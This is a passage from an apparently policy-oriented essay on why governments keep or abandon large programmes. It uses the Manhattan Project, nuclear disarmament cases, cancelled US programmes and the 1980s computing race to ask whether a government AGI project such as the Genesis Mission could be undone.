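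By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making little progress. The British had a spy in Germany, could easily follow the movements of the physicist Werner Heisenberg, and saw no sign of the industrial plants that a bomb would need. Groves would not rely on this conclusion. He wrote in January 1944 that the Americans first had to explain away German scientists' early interest in the problem and repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material.

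Other leaders were already less worried. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told several members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with the enemy. In June he spoke of the race to some of them in the past tense. In November, eight months before the first American test, American investigators following the armies across Europe found German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the investigators' scientific leader, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes his later description of this evidence as "irrefutable". At the time, though, he wanted more confirmation, and Groves seems to have kept some doubts until the spring.

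### Rotblat and those who stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, to deter Hitler from using one. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. When Rotblat learned late that year that the Germans had abandoned their project, he wrote, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Wellerstein describes him as the only scientist there who left, and notes that a biographer has suggested other motives as well.

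Before Rotblat left, the laboratory's intelligence chief produced a thick file accusing him of spying for the Soviet Union. Rotblat showed that much of it was invented. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but still ordered him not to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed that Rotblat would say he was worried about his wife in Poland.

Rotblat later asked colleagues why they had stayed. Most often they said they wanted to know whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought these people were a minority and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. Richard Feynman, who also worked at Los Alamos, said much later that in the rush to finish he had forgotten to think about why he joined (Byers, 2002, *Physicists and the 1945 Decision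 to Drop the Bomb*).

### Why the work goes on

Money already spent makes a programme harder to stop, sometimes for good reasons. If a government expects a weapon to cost $2 billion and thinks it is worth $1 billion, it shouldn't start. But if it has already spent $1.5 billion, finishing costs only another $0.5 billion and is worth it. By late 1944 the United States had built most of its plants for the atomic bomb, so carrying on might well have been worth the remaining cost.

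The officials who ran the project and advised the president also had their own reputations to protect, an interest the country didn't share. Jack Madigan of the War Department predicted that Congress wouldn't investigate the project if it succeeded. "If it doesn't," he added, "they won't investigate anything else." In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed the wartime economy, warned Roosevelt that failure would bring "relentless investigation and criticism". Groves wrote the same month that flinching from using the bomb would make a "complete mess" of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. Makhijani, who quotes Madigan and Byrnes, argued in 1995 that the project had taken such a huge share of wartime resources that officials had to show it had helped to win the war.

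This pressure seems to have had more effect on officials than on Truman, who became president when Roosevelt died in April. Wellerstein writes in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that, to Groves's relief, Truman "did not show any concern" about the cost at his first full briefing.

A programme also creates organisations that depend on it. William Walker (2020), in *On Nuclear Embeddedness and (Ir)Reversibility*, describes how a state that moves from developing nuclear weapons to deploying them builds a "production estate" of factories and suppliers and an "operational estate" of bases, launch sites and command systems. These estates can come to depend on seemingly unrelated industries. Cox and colleagues (2016) argue that Britain's commitment to civil nuclear power is hard to explain without its wish to remain able to build nuclear submarines, since both need similar engineers and suppliers.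 They concede that British energy policy documents never mention this motive, so their case rests on inference. If they are right, anyone trying to close the submarine programme would also face opposition from people who build power stations.

Secrecy keeps out the people most likely to object. In 1944 the War Department refused to let Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, look into the Manhattan Project. Albert Engel, a congressman, threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned what the money was for. Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, recorded telling him that it was of the utmost importance to have no public discussion. The project's scientists knew little more about the plans for using the bomb. In May 1943 its governing committee discussed dropping the first one on the Japanese fleet at Truk, a harbour in the Pacific, partly because the Japanese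 would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, was astonished to learn of this from Makhijani in 1995.

Insiders may still criticise a secret programme well, since they can speak freely without a public audience, but William Walker argues that secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether they do. Secrecy also makes officials more afraid of blame, because those who have refused for years to explain their spending can expect harsh criticism if it produces nothing.

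New aims can replace the old one without anyone formally deciding on them. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves (1945) wrote that April that the bomb should win the war more quickly and save American lives. He did not present it as a defence against a German bomb. He added that the country would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons, an aim with no obvious end date. In an interview, Groves (1963) said that he had wanted to protect the project's secrets from Russia almost from the start.

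Finally, stopping is frightening if a rival might continue. A British government committee had put this fear into words in July 1941, writing that "no nation would care to risk being caught without" so decisive a weapon. Suppose that being without the bomb when Germany had one would be 50 times as bad as the cost of continuing. The United States should then continue unless the chance of a German bomb is below 2 percent. If it starts at 50 percent, and a search that would miss a real programme one time in ten finds nothing, the chance falls to about 9 percent:

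(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09

That isn't low enough to justify stopping. A second, independent search of the same quality would lower it to 1 percent, which is low enough. Groves's caution in January 1944 therefore made sense, but after Strasbourg it was harder to defend as a reason to continue.

A search can show that a feared threat doesn't exist only when the rival is a particular country. In *Memorandum discussed with the President*, Stimson (1945) told Truman that the United States almost certainly couldn't remain the only country able to build the bomb. The British government later justified replacing Trident, its submarine-based nuclear missile system, as "insurance against the uncertainties and risks of the future". No inspection could rule out such risks. William Walker, drawing on work by the political scientists Benoît Pelopidas and Nick Ritchie, objects to the comparison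 with insurance because nobody could collect a payment after a nuclear war and owning the weapons creates dangers of its own.

### Momentum or choice?

Historians have argued mainly about why the United States used the bomb, a slightly different question from why it kept building it. J. Samuel Walker's *The Decision to Use the Bomb* reviews the dispute up to about 1990. In 1961 Herbert Feis argued that the United States hadn't needed the bomb to defeat Japan, but that its leaders sincerely expected it to save lives. Gar Alperovitz replied in 1965 that they had dropped it mainly to impress the Soviet Union. In 1975 Martin Sherwin and Barton Bernstein each argued that the main aim was to end the war and that putting pressure on the Soviets was secondary. Both stressed how much Truman had inherited from Roosevelt. Sherwin found that senior officials had never seriously questioned whether to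 use the bomb once it was ready.

In *Why We Dropped the Bomb*, Bernstein (2005) describes Truman's decision as partly "the acceptance of bureaucratic momentum". Truman felt no need to reappraise the project, but he also expected using the bomb to save American lives, punish Japan, justify the expense and perhaps make the Soviets easier to deal with. Bernstein thinks any powerful country with the bomb would have used it in that war.

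Others give Truman an even smaller part. Groves wrote in his memoirs, excerpted on the blog Isegoria (2025), that the president's decision was "one of noninterference". In *Who Approved the Trinity Test*, Anders (1988) looked for presidential approval of the first test, but the results were inconclusive. He suggests that the project had so much momentum by late 1944 that the president may simply have decided not to intervene. Wellerstein argues in a book that Truman took no part in the decision to use the bomb, according to *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), a summary by Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society.

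On the other side, Kuznick argues that Truman had a choice about using the bomb and was responsible for it. Scientists had warned that a surprise attack could start an uncontrollable arms race, and their warnings reached Truman's closest advisers, if not the president himself. In one of these warnings, the Franck Report of June 1945, scientists from the Chicago laboratory proposed that the government first demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place. A panel of senior scientists, including Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, told the government that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", and the government turned the proposal down.

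Continuing the bomb programme was a fairly straightforward choice for Roosevelt and Winston Churchill because their original reason for it had changed less than the scientists' had. Rotblat wanted to deter Hitler, and by late 1944 he no longer needed a bomb for that. Roosevelt wanted a weapon that could help win the war. According to Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Drop*, Groves recalled that on December 30, 1944, more than a month after the Strasbourg discovery, Roosevelt was still willing to use it on Germany. In September 1944, he and Churchill had already agreed that they might use it on Japan.

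The period after Japan's surrender is a better test of momentum, because the United States was no longer at war. Scientists left and work slowed, but the plants stayed open. Momentum was enough to preserve the capability, but not the wartime pace. Rivalry explains the large arsenals better than momentum does, because they came after relations with the Soviet Union had broken down and, above all, after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

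### Technological momentum and nuclear embeddedness

The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" for the way large technical systems become harder to redirect as they grow. People outside a system can shape it while it is young and small, but a mature system has plants, trained staff and organisations that all need to be kept busy, so it increasingly shapes the society around it. Hughes thought a strong enough outside force, such as a war or an economic crisis, could still change a system's direction, so he didn't believe that technology controls history.

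One of Hughes's examples was the German chemical industry. Before the First World War, engineers at BASF learned to make ammonia at very high pressure, and during the war they helped supply Germany with explosives. After the war they had expensive equipment and rare skills but less demand, so they turned to making methanol and then petrol from coal. The petrol cost too much to compete with imported oil, and in December 1933 IG Farben, the company that BASF had joined, accepted a price guarantee from Hitler's new government. Hughes thought the need to find a use for this technology helped draw the company into cooperating with the Nazis.

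William Walker studies the same hardening in nuclear weapons. He calls the process of becoming resistant to change "entrenchment", and a state can still reverse it. Embeddedness is a hardened form that is very difficult to reverse, and permanence means that reversal is impossible in any human timeframe. He thinks that states usually become embedded when they openly decide to deploy the weapons, and he lists six signs:

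- Factories, laboratories, bases and command systems support the weapons.
- Military plans and diplomacy assume that the state has them.
- Rivals respond, and their responses seem to justify having more.
- Leaders and citizens come to see the weapons as part of what makes the country important.
- The government has an official story about why they are necessary, and anyone who challenges it risks losing influence over nuclear policy.
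- Other powers accept the situation and stop trying to reverse it.

No state with all six signs has given up its nuclear weapons. South Africa built seven warheads and dismantled them, but Walker considers its programme entrenched rather than embedded because it didn't show these signs. This reasoning could be circular. If scholars call a state embedded partly because it kept its weapons, the fact that it kept them can't confirm the theory. The list is still useful for comparing today's nuclear states, since it shows what each would have to undo to disarm.

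Embedded programmes also have to keep replacing their missiles and submarines as they wear out. Each replacement gives a government a chance to stop, but governments don't necessarily treat it as one. According to Walker, when Britain's government began its campaign to renew Trident in 2006, it assumed that continuing was worthwhile and concentrated on getting the decision through Parliament. He attributes the renewal mainly to Britain's wish to remain a great power and keep its special relationship with the United States, and to the difficulty of closing such an established enterprise.

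Pelopidas uses "nuclear eternity" to mean the assumption that nuclear weapons will always exist, which leads officials and experts to stop planning for any other future. Considine (2022), in *Narrative and nuclear weapons politics*, traces part of this to how people tell the story of the Manhattan Project. Popular and academic accounts usually present it as a race against time, won by brilliant men, to make a weapon that humanity was bound to build sooner or later. They rarely dwell on the fact that Germany had dropped out of the race in 1942. People who begin with that story find it hard to imagine the weapons going away.

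These explanations place much of the cause inside the state, but many scholars of international relations argue that countries keep nuclear weapons because no world government exists to protect them. Walker accepts that this argument has merit, but most countries live under the same conditions without nuclear weapons. He concludes that foreign threats and domestic interests have become so entangled that a government trying to remove one still has to deal with the other.

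### Rendall's account of lock-in

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to any powerful new technology. Early on, people can easily control the technology but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). He didn't think the dilemma was hopeless, and recommended rules that governments could revise as evidence came in.

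Matthew Rendall, who also co-wrote the paper on the triple risk of an AI race, applies the dilemma to nuclear weapons in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026). He asks how such a dangerous technology came to stay. "Macrosecuritisation" means getting people to treat something as a threat to all of humanity that justifies extraordinary measures. Rendall argues that this failed in the 1940s because people disagreed about the danger. Leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy, and some wanted a world government. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people understood the threat, armies and alliances had formed around the weapons and made them hard to remove.

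The second part of his argument explains why later generations, who did understand the danger, kept the weapons anyway. Many people think that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer, at the price of far greater destruction if one happens. This can be a bad bargain in the long run while looking good to everyone alive at a given time. The numbers below are invented:

| | Without nuclear weapons | With nuclear weapons |
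|---|---|---|
| Chance of a major war each year | 2% | 0.5% |
| Deaths if it happens | 50 million | 1 billion |
| Average deaths per year | 1 million | 5 million |
| Chance of 30 years without a major war | 55% | 86% |

On average, nuclear weapons kill five times as many people, but a generation that keeps them has an 86 percent chance of seeing no major war. The next generation faces the same odds and can reason the same way. Over 300 years, though, the chance of at least one nuclear war is 78 percent. Much of the expected harm also falls on foreigners and people not yet born, who have no vote. In an earlier paper, Rendall calls deterrence a "front-loaded good" because its benefits come early and most of its harm comes late.

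Rendall doesn't claim that voters work this out cynically. In surveys, many Americans and Russians put the chance of nuclear war surprisingly high, but few name it among their country's main problems. Jobs and prices affect them now, while nuclear war seems far off and beyond their control. A politician who will leave office in a few years has a similar reason to deal with other problems first.

The first part of his account probably puts too much weight on disagreement about the danger. Even if Truman and Stalin had both believed the bomb threatened humanity, each would still have needed to know that the other wasn't secretly building one. Rabitz (2025) gives a more general explanation of why early control fails in *A theory of international technology regulation*. When a technology is new, states are unsure what it will do and a few of them have most of the capacity to develop it, so they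 can agree only on weak rules. Agreement becomes easier later, but by then states have built institutions around the technology and the weak early rules have become hard to replace.

The second part depends on nuclear deterrence doing more harm than good. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, thought it did more good, because even reckless leaders are careful when weapons are so destructive. If he was right, states keep the weapons for a reason that still holds, and there is less lock-in to explain. In the invented table, the weapons would save lives on average if the yearly chance of nuclear war were below 0.1 percent instead of 0.5 percent. Eighty years without a nuclear war between great powers is too short a record to measure so small a risk.

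Rendall's account also has to allow for the fall in the world's nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000 today. The United States and Russia gave up most of their weapons when the Cold War ended, and dismantled many of them under treaties that let each side inspect the other. But they kept enough to destroy each other, and both continued to rely on deterrence.

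## How often have governments stopped such programmes?

Governments have often stopped large programmes. The United States had closed more than half of its post-war agencies by 1997, and most of the countries that once considered building nuclear weapons have none. In the 1980s Japan, the United States and Europe competed to build intelligent computers, then stopped competing without a treaty. But no leading power seems to have given up a programme it considered vital to its security while it believed a rival was about to succeed.

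### The life expectancy of a government programme

The belief that government programmes never die comes partly from looking at the ones that survived. The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that people think of Social Security and the interstate highways and overlook the programmes that did not survive.

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed the 2,059 federal domestic programmes that the United States established between 1971 and 2003. According to Patashnik, they found that a programme had a 4 to 5 percent chance of ending or changing form in each of its first ten years. At those rates, 34 to 40 percent would do so within a decade. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports that programmes were more at risk when control of Congress changed parties, and that terminations rose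 sharply in Ronald Reagan's first year as president.

Government agencies end at a similar rate. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) examined 426 agencies that the United States created from 1946 onwards and found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997. That is 59 percent, although the article says 62. The annual rate was just under 4 percent, which would give a new agency about an even chance of lasting 18 years. The risk of termination was about 67 percent higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when the agency was created. The risk also roughly doubled when one party held both Congress and the White House. Agencies created by law were about half as likely to be terminated as those created by executive action.

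In 1976 Herbert Kaufman had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that only 27 of 421 agencies had closed. Lewis points out that Kaufman's sample left out every agency created after 1923 and closed before 1973. Kaufman and Lewis also defined death differently, which Libgober (2020) considers the main difficulty in this debate. Lewis counted an agency as dead if it lost its name, its place in the government and some of its functions, even if the staff carried on elsewhere. By that definition the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the Manhattan Project's plants, died in January 1975, but its successors kept the laboratories, and Los Alamos still designs nuclear warheads.

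Neither set of figures covers the programmes most relevant here. Berry and his colleagues looked at domestic programmes, and Lewis excluded research institutions such as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, so a weapons laboratory would fall outside both. The link with changes of party also suggests that a programme is less likely to be stopped if both parties want it.

Governments can close even large, old agencies. In 2025 the Trump administration closed USAID, the US foreign aid agency founded in 1961. Its workforce fell by 92 percent, according to American University (2026).

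### Countries that gave up the bomb

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because governments usually want them for protection against an enemy. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen launched one, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so the further a country went, the less likely it was to end up without them:

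| Countries that got at least this far | Number | Without nuclear weapons today |
|---|---|---|
| Explored a programme | 31 | 22 (71%) |
| Launched a programme | 17 | 8 (47%) |
| Acquired deliverable weapons | 10 | 1 (10%) |

These counts depend on judgement. NTI's *Overview of the Nuclear Disarmament Resource Collection* lists Argentina among the countries that abandoned a programme, but the political scientist Jacques Hymans concluded that Argentina never had a nuclear weapons project. A country without the bomb also may not have chosen to give it up. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and international inspectors dismantled Iraq's programme after the country lost the 1991 Gulf War. Iran, whose nuclear sites Israel and the United States bombed in 2025, may not have given up the aim of getting the bomb.

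Even so, governments have shown more restraint than experts expected. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the CIA said that ten more countries had the means and the motive to build a bomb. Only North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa later acquired one, according to the history website Bunk. According to *Delaying Doomsday* (Mehta, 2020), about three times as many countries have given up nuclear weapons or the pursuit of them as have kept an arsenal.

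Sweden stopped after some 20 years of nuclear weapons research, although it was neutral, with no military allies, and lay close to the Soviet Union. The governing party was divided over the bomb, and by the 1960s many officers thought it would take money from the aircraft and ships they needed more. In 1968 Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

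South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear arsenal and dismantled all of it. By 1989 it had six bombs that aircraft could carry and parts of a seventh, so some accounts list seven. F. W. de Klerk became president that September and ordered an end to the programme within months. Technicians took the bombs apart, and the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. De Klerk revealed all this to parliament only in March 1993. He put the cost at less than 800 million rand, or about $250 million at the time.

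The threat that had justified the bombs had largely gone. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, neighbouring Namibia was becoming independent, and the Soviet Union was losing interest in southern Africa. The bombs had also become an obstacle to ending South Africa's isolation. Some critics suspect that white leaders also wanted to keep nuclear weapons from a government led by Nelson Mandela's party.

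Secrecy may have made the decision easier. It usually shields a programme from critics, but here it also left the bombs without public supporters. Voters had not come to see them as part of South Africa's importance, and no ally relied on them. The programme was also small, with a few hundred staff when it ended.

### Programmes that the United States cancelled

The United States has stopped several of its own large programmes, including one that made weapons:

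| Programme | Federal money spent | How far it got | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive biological weapons | Roughly $700 million | Stockpiles, a production plant and large field tests | President Nixon renounced the weapons in 1969 |
| Supersonic transport | About $1 billion | Two unfinished prototypes | Congress refused further money in 1971 |
| Apollo | About $25 billion | Six Moon landings | NASA cancelled the last three planned missions in 1970 |
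| Superconducting Super Collider | About $2 billion | More than 20 km of an 87 km tunnel | Congress cancelled it in 1993 |

When Richard Nixon took office in January 1969, the US biological weapons programme had been running since the Second World War. His administration ordered a thorough review of it while Congress was questioning a nerve gas test that seemed to have killed thousands of sheep in Utah. Officials concluded that germs were slow and unpredictable weapons and that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that the United States was helping to develop a cheap means of mass killing that poorer countries could copy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option to make biological weapons, but Nixon overruled them that November. The United States had destroyed its stockpile by 1973, and part of Fort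 Detrick, the programme's main laboratory, became a cancer research centre.

The supersonic transport was an American passenger aircraft meant to beat foreign rivals. President Kennedy launched the project in 1963, soon after Britain and France had agreed to build Concorde. Congress narrowly voted to end the project in March 1971, after both Concorde and a Soviet supersonic airliner had flown. Supporters had warned that the United States would lose its lead in aviation. Opponents had objected to the noise and asked why taxpayers should pay most of the cost of a commercial aircraft if it was going to be profitable. The House of Representatives voted to revive the project in May, but Boeing said restarting would be expensive, and the Senate refused.

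The race to build a supersonic airliner turned out to offer little to win. Airlines put only 14 Concordes into service, and the Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months.

Apollo had beaten its rival before NASA cut it short. But spending had begun to fall in the late 1960s, well before the first landing in July 1969, because the government was also paying for the Vietnam War and new social programmes. The cancelled missions are a counterexample to the argument that money already spent keeps a programme going. NASA had already built the giant rockets for them, so flying them would have cost far less than the earlier missions, but it cancelled them anyway. NASA survived and moved on to the space shuttle, but much of the capability disappeared, and nobody returned to the Moon in the fifty years after December 1972.

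The Superconducting Super Collider was a particle accelerator in Texas. Its estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to about $11 billion in 1993, and foreign governments contributed less than its planners had hoped. The end of the Cold War had also made scientific prestige seem less urgent. In June 1993 the House spared the international space station, which had contractors in many more states, by a single vote, and rejected the collider by a wide margin the next day. CERN, the European laboratory, was planning a smaller accelerator, and physicists used it in 2012 to discover the Higgs boson, one of the particles they would have looked for in Texas.

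### The computing race of the 1980s

The closest precedent for a national AI race began in October 1981, when Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry invited foreign researchers to Tokyo to hear about a "fifth generation" of computers. Earlier generations had been based on vacuum tubes, transistors and increasingly dense chips. The new machines were supposed to use many processors working in parallel to reason from facts and rules that programmers wrote in formal logic. The planners hoped that they would eventually translate, hold conversations and give expert advice. In April 1982 the ministry set up a research institute called ICOT, staffed it with about 40 researchers on loan, mostly from companies, and gave it ten years.

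Japanese companies had just taken much of the market for memory chips from American ones, so the plan caused alarm. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation* that Japan could come to dominate computing, and with it much of the world economy. They called for a large American response. Feigenbaum was an expert on the subject but also had a commercial interest in it, because he had co-founded companies that sold expert systems, which were programs that applied rules taken from human specialists.

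Four responses followed within about three years:

- American computer and chip companies formed a research consortium, MCC, in 1982.
- Britain began the Alvey Programme in 1983, with £200 million from the government and £150 million from industry.
- DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced its Strategic Computing programme in 1983. It asked for $600 million over five years and spent about $1 billion over ten.
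- The European Community began ESPRIT in 1984, with a first phase worth about 1.5 billion ECU (the forerunner of the euro), half of it from companies.

Strategic Computing promised three military demonstrations: a driverless vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help admirals manage battles at sea. Fear of Japan helped to persuade Congress to support the programme, but Japan was not its only cause. According to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of the programme, Robert Kahn, the DARPA official behind it, already wanted a large increase in computing research.

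Japan's plan set off reactions abroad, but Japan did not respond by speeding up or starting a larger programme, and the contest never became a self-reinforcing race. ICOT spent about 54 billion yen (more than $400 million) over its ten years, roughly half of what its early plans had suggested.

ICOT then met many of its technical targets, but few people wanted what it produced. Its last machines linked hundreds of processors and could make more than 100 million logical inferences a second. By then, ordinary workstations were so fast and cheap that special reasoning computers had lost most of their advantage. Writing down an expert's rules had also proved slow, and the resulting programs failed on anything their rules didn't cover. In 1992 the ministry offered ICOT's software free to anyone. The institute closed in 1995 after a small follow-on project.

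DARPA's Strategic Computing programme ended gradually, without a formal cancellation. In a 1985 demonstration, its driverless vehicle followed a road for about a kilometre at roughly 3 km an hour, and DARPA stopped work on the vehicle before the end of the decade. In 1987 Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who doubted that AI was close to paying off, took over DARPA's computing office and cut its AI funding heavily. DARPA moved money to supercomputers, where progress was easier to see, and by 1993 Strategic Computing no longer existed as a separate programme.

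Alvey ended after its planned term, and the British government declined to pay for a successor on the same scale. ESPRIT lasted until 1998, when the European Commission folded it into a broader research programme. MCC's members voted to dissolve it in 2000.

Several things made Japan's Fifth Generation programme easy to stop. ICOT, the institute that ran it, had a fixed end date, and its researchers could go back to the companies that had lent them. No armed forces had come to depend on the new machines. ICOT also published its work and received foreign visitors, so Americans could see that Japan was not about to take over computing. By contrast, American analysts had needed spy satellites to find out in 1961 that they had overestimated the Soviet missile force.

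But these governments gave up on a technology that had disappointed them, so they never had to decide whether to stop one that was working, or whether to trust a rival to stop too. The knowledge also remained after the programmes ended. Strategic Computing, for example, had paid for research on driverless vans at Carnegie Mellon University, where work on self-driving vehicles continued for decades.

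### Has a leading power stopped with its rival close to success?

A list of cancelled programmes can mislead because it will tend to include the ones that were easiest to end. Bleek's count is better evidence because it includes both countries that stopped and countries that carried on. But most of those that stopped were small or middle-sized, and some, such as South Korea and Taiwan, were under heavy pressure from the United States, which they relied on for protection. None of the five great powers that acquired nuclear weapons has given them up.

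The sample is also very small. Even if we treat the ten countries that acquired the bomb as independent cases, which they aren't, one reversal in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent.

The supersonic transport is a clear case of a leading power stopping when its rivals were ahead. Congress refused to fund it even though Concorde was already flying. The collider is a weaker case, since CERN's machine was still only planned. In both cases, though, the United States risked losing sales or prestige, not being coerced by a rival.

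The American missile defence system Safeguard bears more directly on security. It cost about $6 billion, and the House voted to shut it down in October 1975, one day after its only site, in North Dakota, became fully operational. The Soviet Union kept a similar system around Moscow, but the United States lost very little by giving up its own. The American site could not have stopped a large Soviet attack, and US officials knew that the United States could overwhelm Moscow's defences too.

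When Germany decided in 1942 to keep its nuclear work small, its officials thought that nobody could build a bomb in time to affect the war. They were wrong about the Americans. Had they known what the Americans were planning in Chicago and New Mexico, they might have chosen differently, although Germany could hardly have afforded the factories. The case is therefore a weaker example of a government stopping than it may seem, and it shows how much such decisions depend on beliefs about the rival.

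The end of the American biological weapons programme is the most important case, because the Soviet Union did not end its own. American officials knew in 1969 that the Soviets could make such weapons, but had little reliable information about whether they did. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on plague, smallpox and anthrax. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the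 programme had existed.

This is strong evidence that one side's restraint doesn't guarantee the other's. Soviet fear of an American programme may also have outlasted the programme itself. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were hiding a programme until he visited their former sites in December 1991. The United States may have encouraged that belief. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, argued that American intelligence had used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme.

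But Nixon's decision lasted. When the United States learned how badly the Soviets had cheated, it spent more on defences against biological weapons but did not start making them again. The cheating had done it little harm because its nuclear weapons could still deter an attack. The same deception about a weapon that could disarm its nuclear forces would have been much harder to accept.

Governments may therefore never stop a programme in the circumstances that matter most, when the prize seems decisive and the rival seems close. It is also possible that they could, but that these circumstances have been too rare to show it.

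### What the endings have in common

In several of these cases, the person who ended the programme had recently taken over and had not started it. Nixon had been president for ten months, de Klerk for a few months at most, and Schwartz had just arrived at DARPA. This fits the statistics on changes of party. Newcomers have less of their reputation at stake, and they can blame their predecessors for the wasted money.

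Many of the programmes also ended before anyone relied on what they produced. No airline had replaced its ordinary jets with the American supersonic transport, and the collider had not yet produced results for physicists. Mehta recommends making nuclear weapons harder to acquire and easier to surrender, according to a review of *Delaying Doomsday* in Strategic Studies Quarterly. Countries have rarely given up nuclear weapons after acquiring them, so both parts of this advice make sense.

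Open budgets helped stop programmes when legislators made the decision. Opponents of the supersonic transport and the collider could read the cost estimates, call their own experts and force a vote. Nixon and de Klerk did not need a vote, and each firmly controlled a weapons programme that few people outside the government would defend.

Programmes were also easier to stop when their staff or facilities could be put to other use. NASA had the shuttle to work on, some of Fort Detrick's buildings went to cancer researchers, and ICOT's staff had jobs waiting. This wasn't essential, since Congress cancelled the collider even though about 2,000 people lost their jobs.

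When governments chose to give up weapons, their leaders had usually decided that their countries could be safe without the weapons. Nixon had a nuclear arsenal, de Klerk's enemies were withdrawing, and Sweden's officers preferred more aircraft. In each case the leaders decided this without first getting proof that every rival had stopped.

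## Could a government AI programme be undone?

A government could undo parts of an AI crash programme fairly easily. It could cut the budget within a year, send the researchers back to their companies and rent out the data centres. But it couldn't recall methods that had leaked, or cancel a programme that a rival had started in response. Nobody has tried undoing one because, as far as the public record shows, neither the United States nor China has a crash programme for AGI. There are only American proposals for one and the Genesis Mission, a science programme with much more modest aims.

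### Proposals for an AGI project

Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The companies might then work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

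He thought only a government could stop Chinese spies from stealing a superintelligent model, and that no chief executive should command something so close to a weapon. Competing companies would also struggle to slow down together after a worrying safety test, while a single project could wait.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). It also asked for multiyear contracts and the military's highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill a project's orders before others.

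CSIS's later proposal, *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, would have the army build and guard the sites, as it did in the 1940s. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year's research, warns that such a project would be hard to set up and secure.

### The Genesis Mission

Trump created the Genesis Mission by order in November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". His press office instead named the Apollo programme as the inspiration, in *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (White House, 2025).

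The mission is meant to speed up science. The Energy Department is supposed to put the government's scientific data and supercomputers on one secure platform, train specialised models there, and build AI agents that test hypotheses and run experiments. The order lists fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, but doesn't mention AGI. The energy secretary can set priorities and pool the department's resources, but has to obey existing law and can spend only what Congress provides.

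The Genesis Mission began without a defined budget. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, though it expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027 (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Darío Gil, who runs the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research money to it (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, mostly as computing power and access to AI models. Nvidia pledged $1 billion of that (Wilkinson 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*).

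Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would provide about $468 million for Genesis work. Gil said in November that a lack of money was limiting the mission, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

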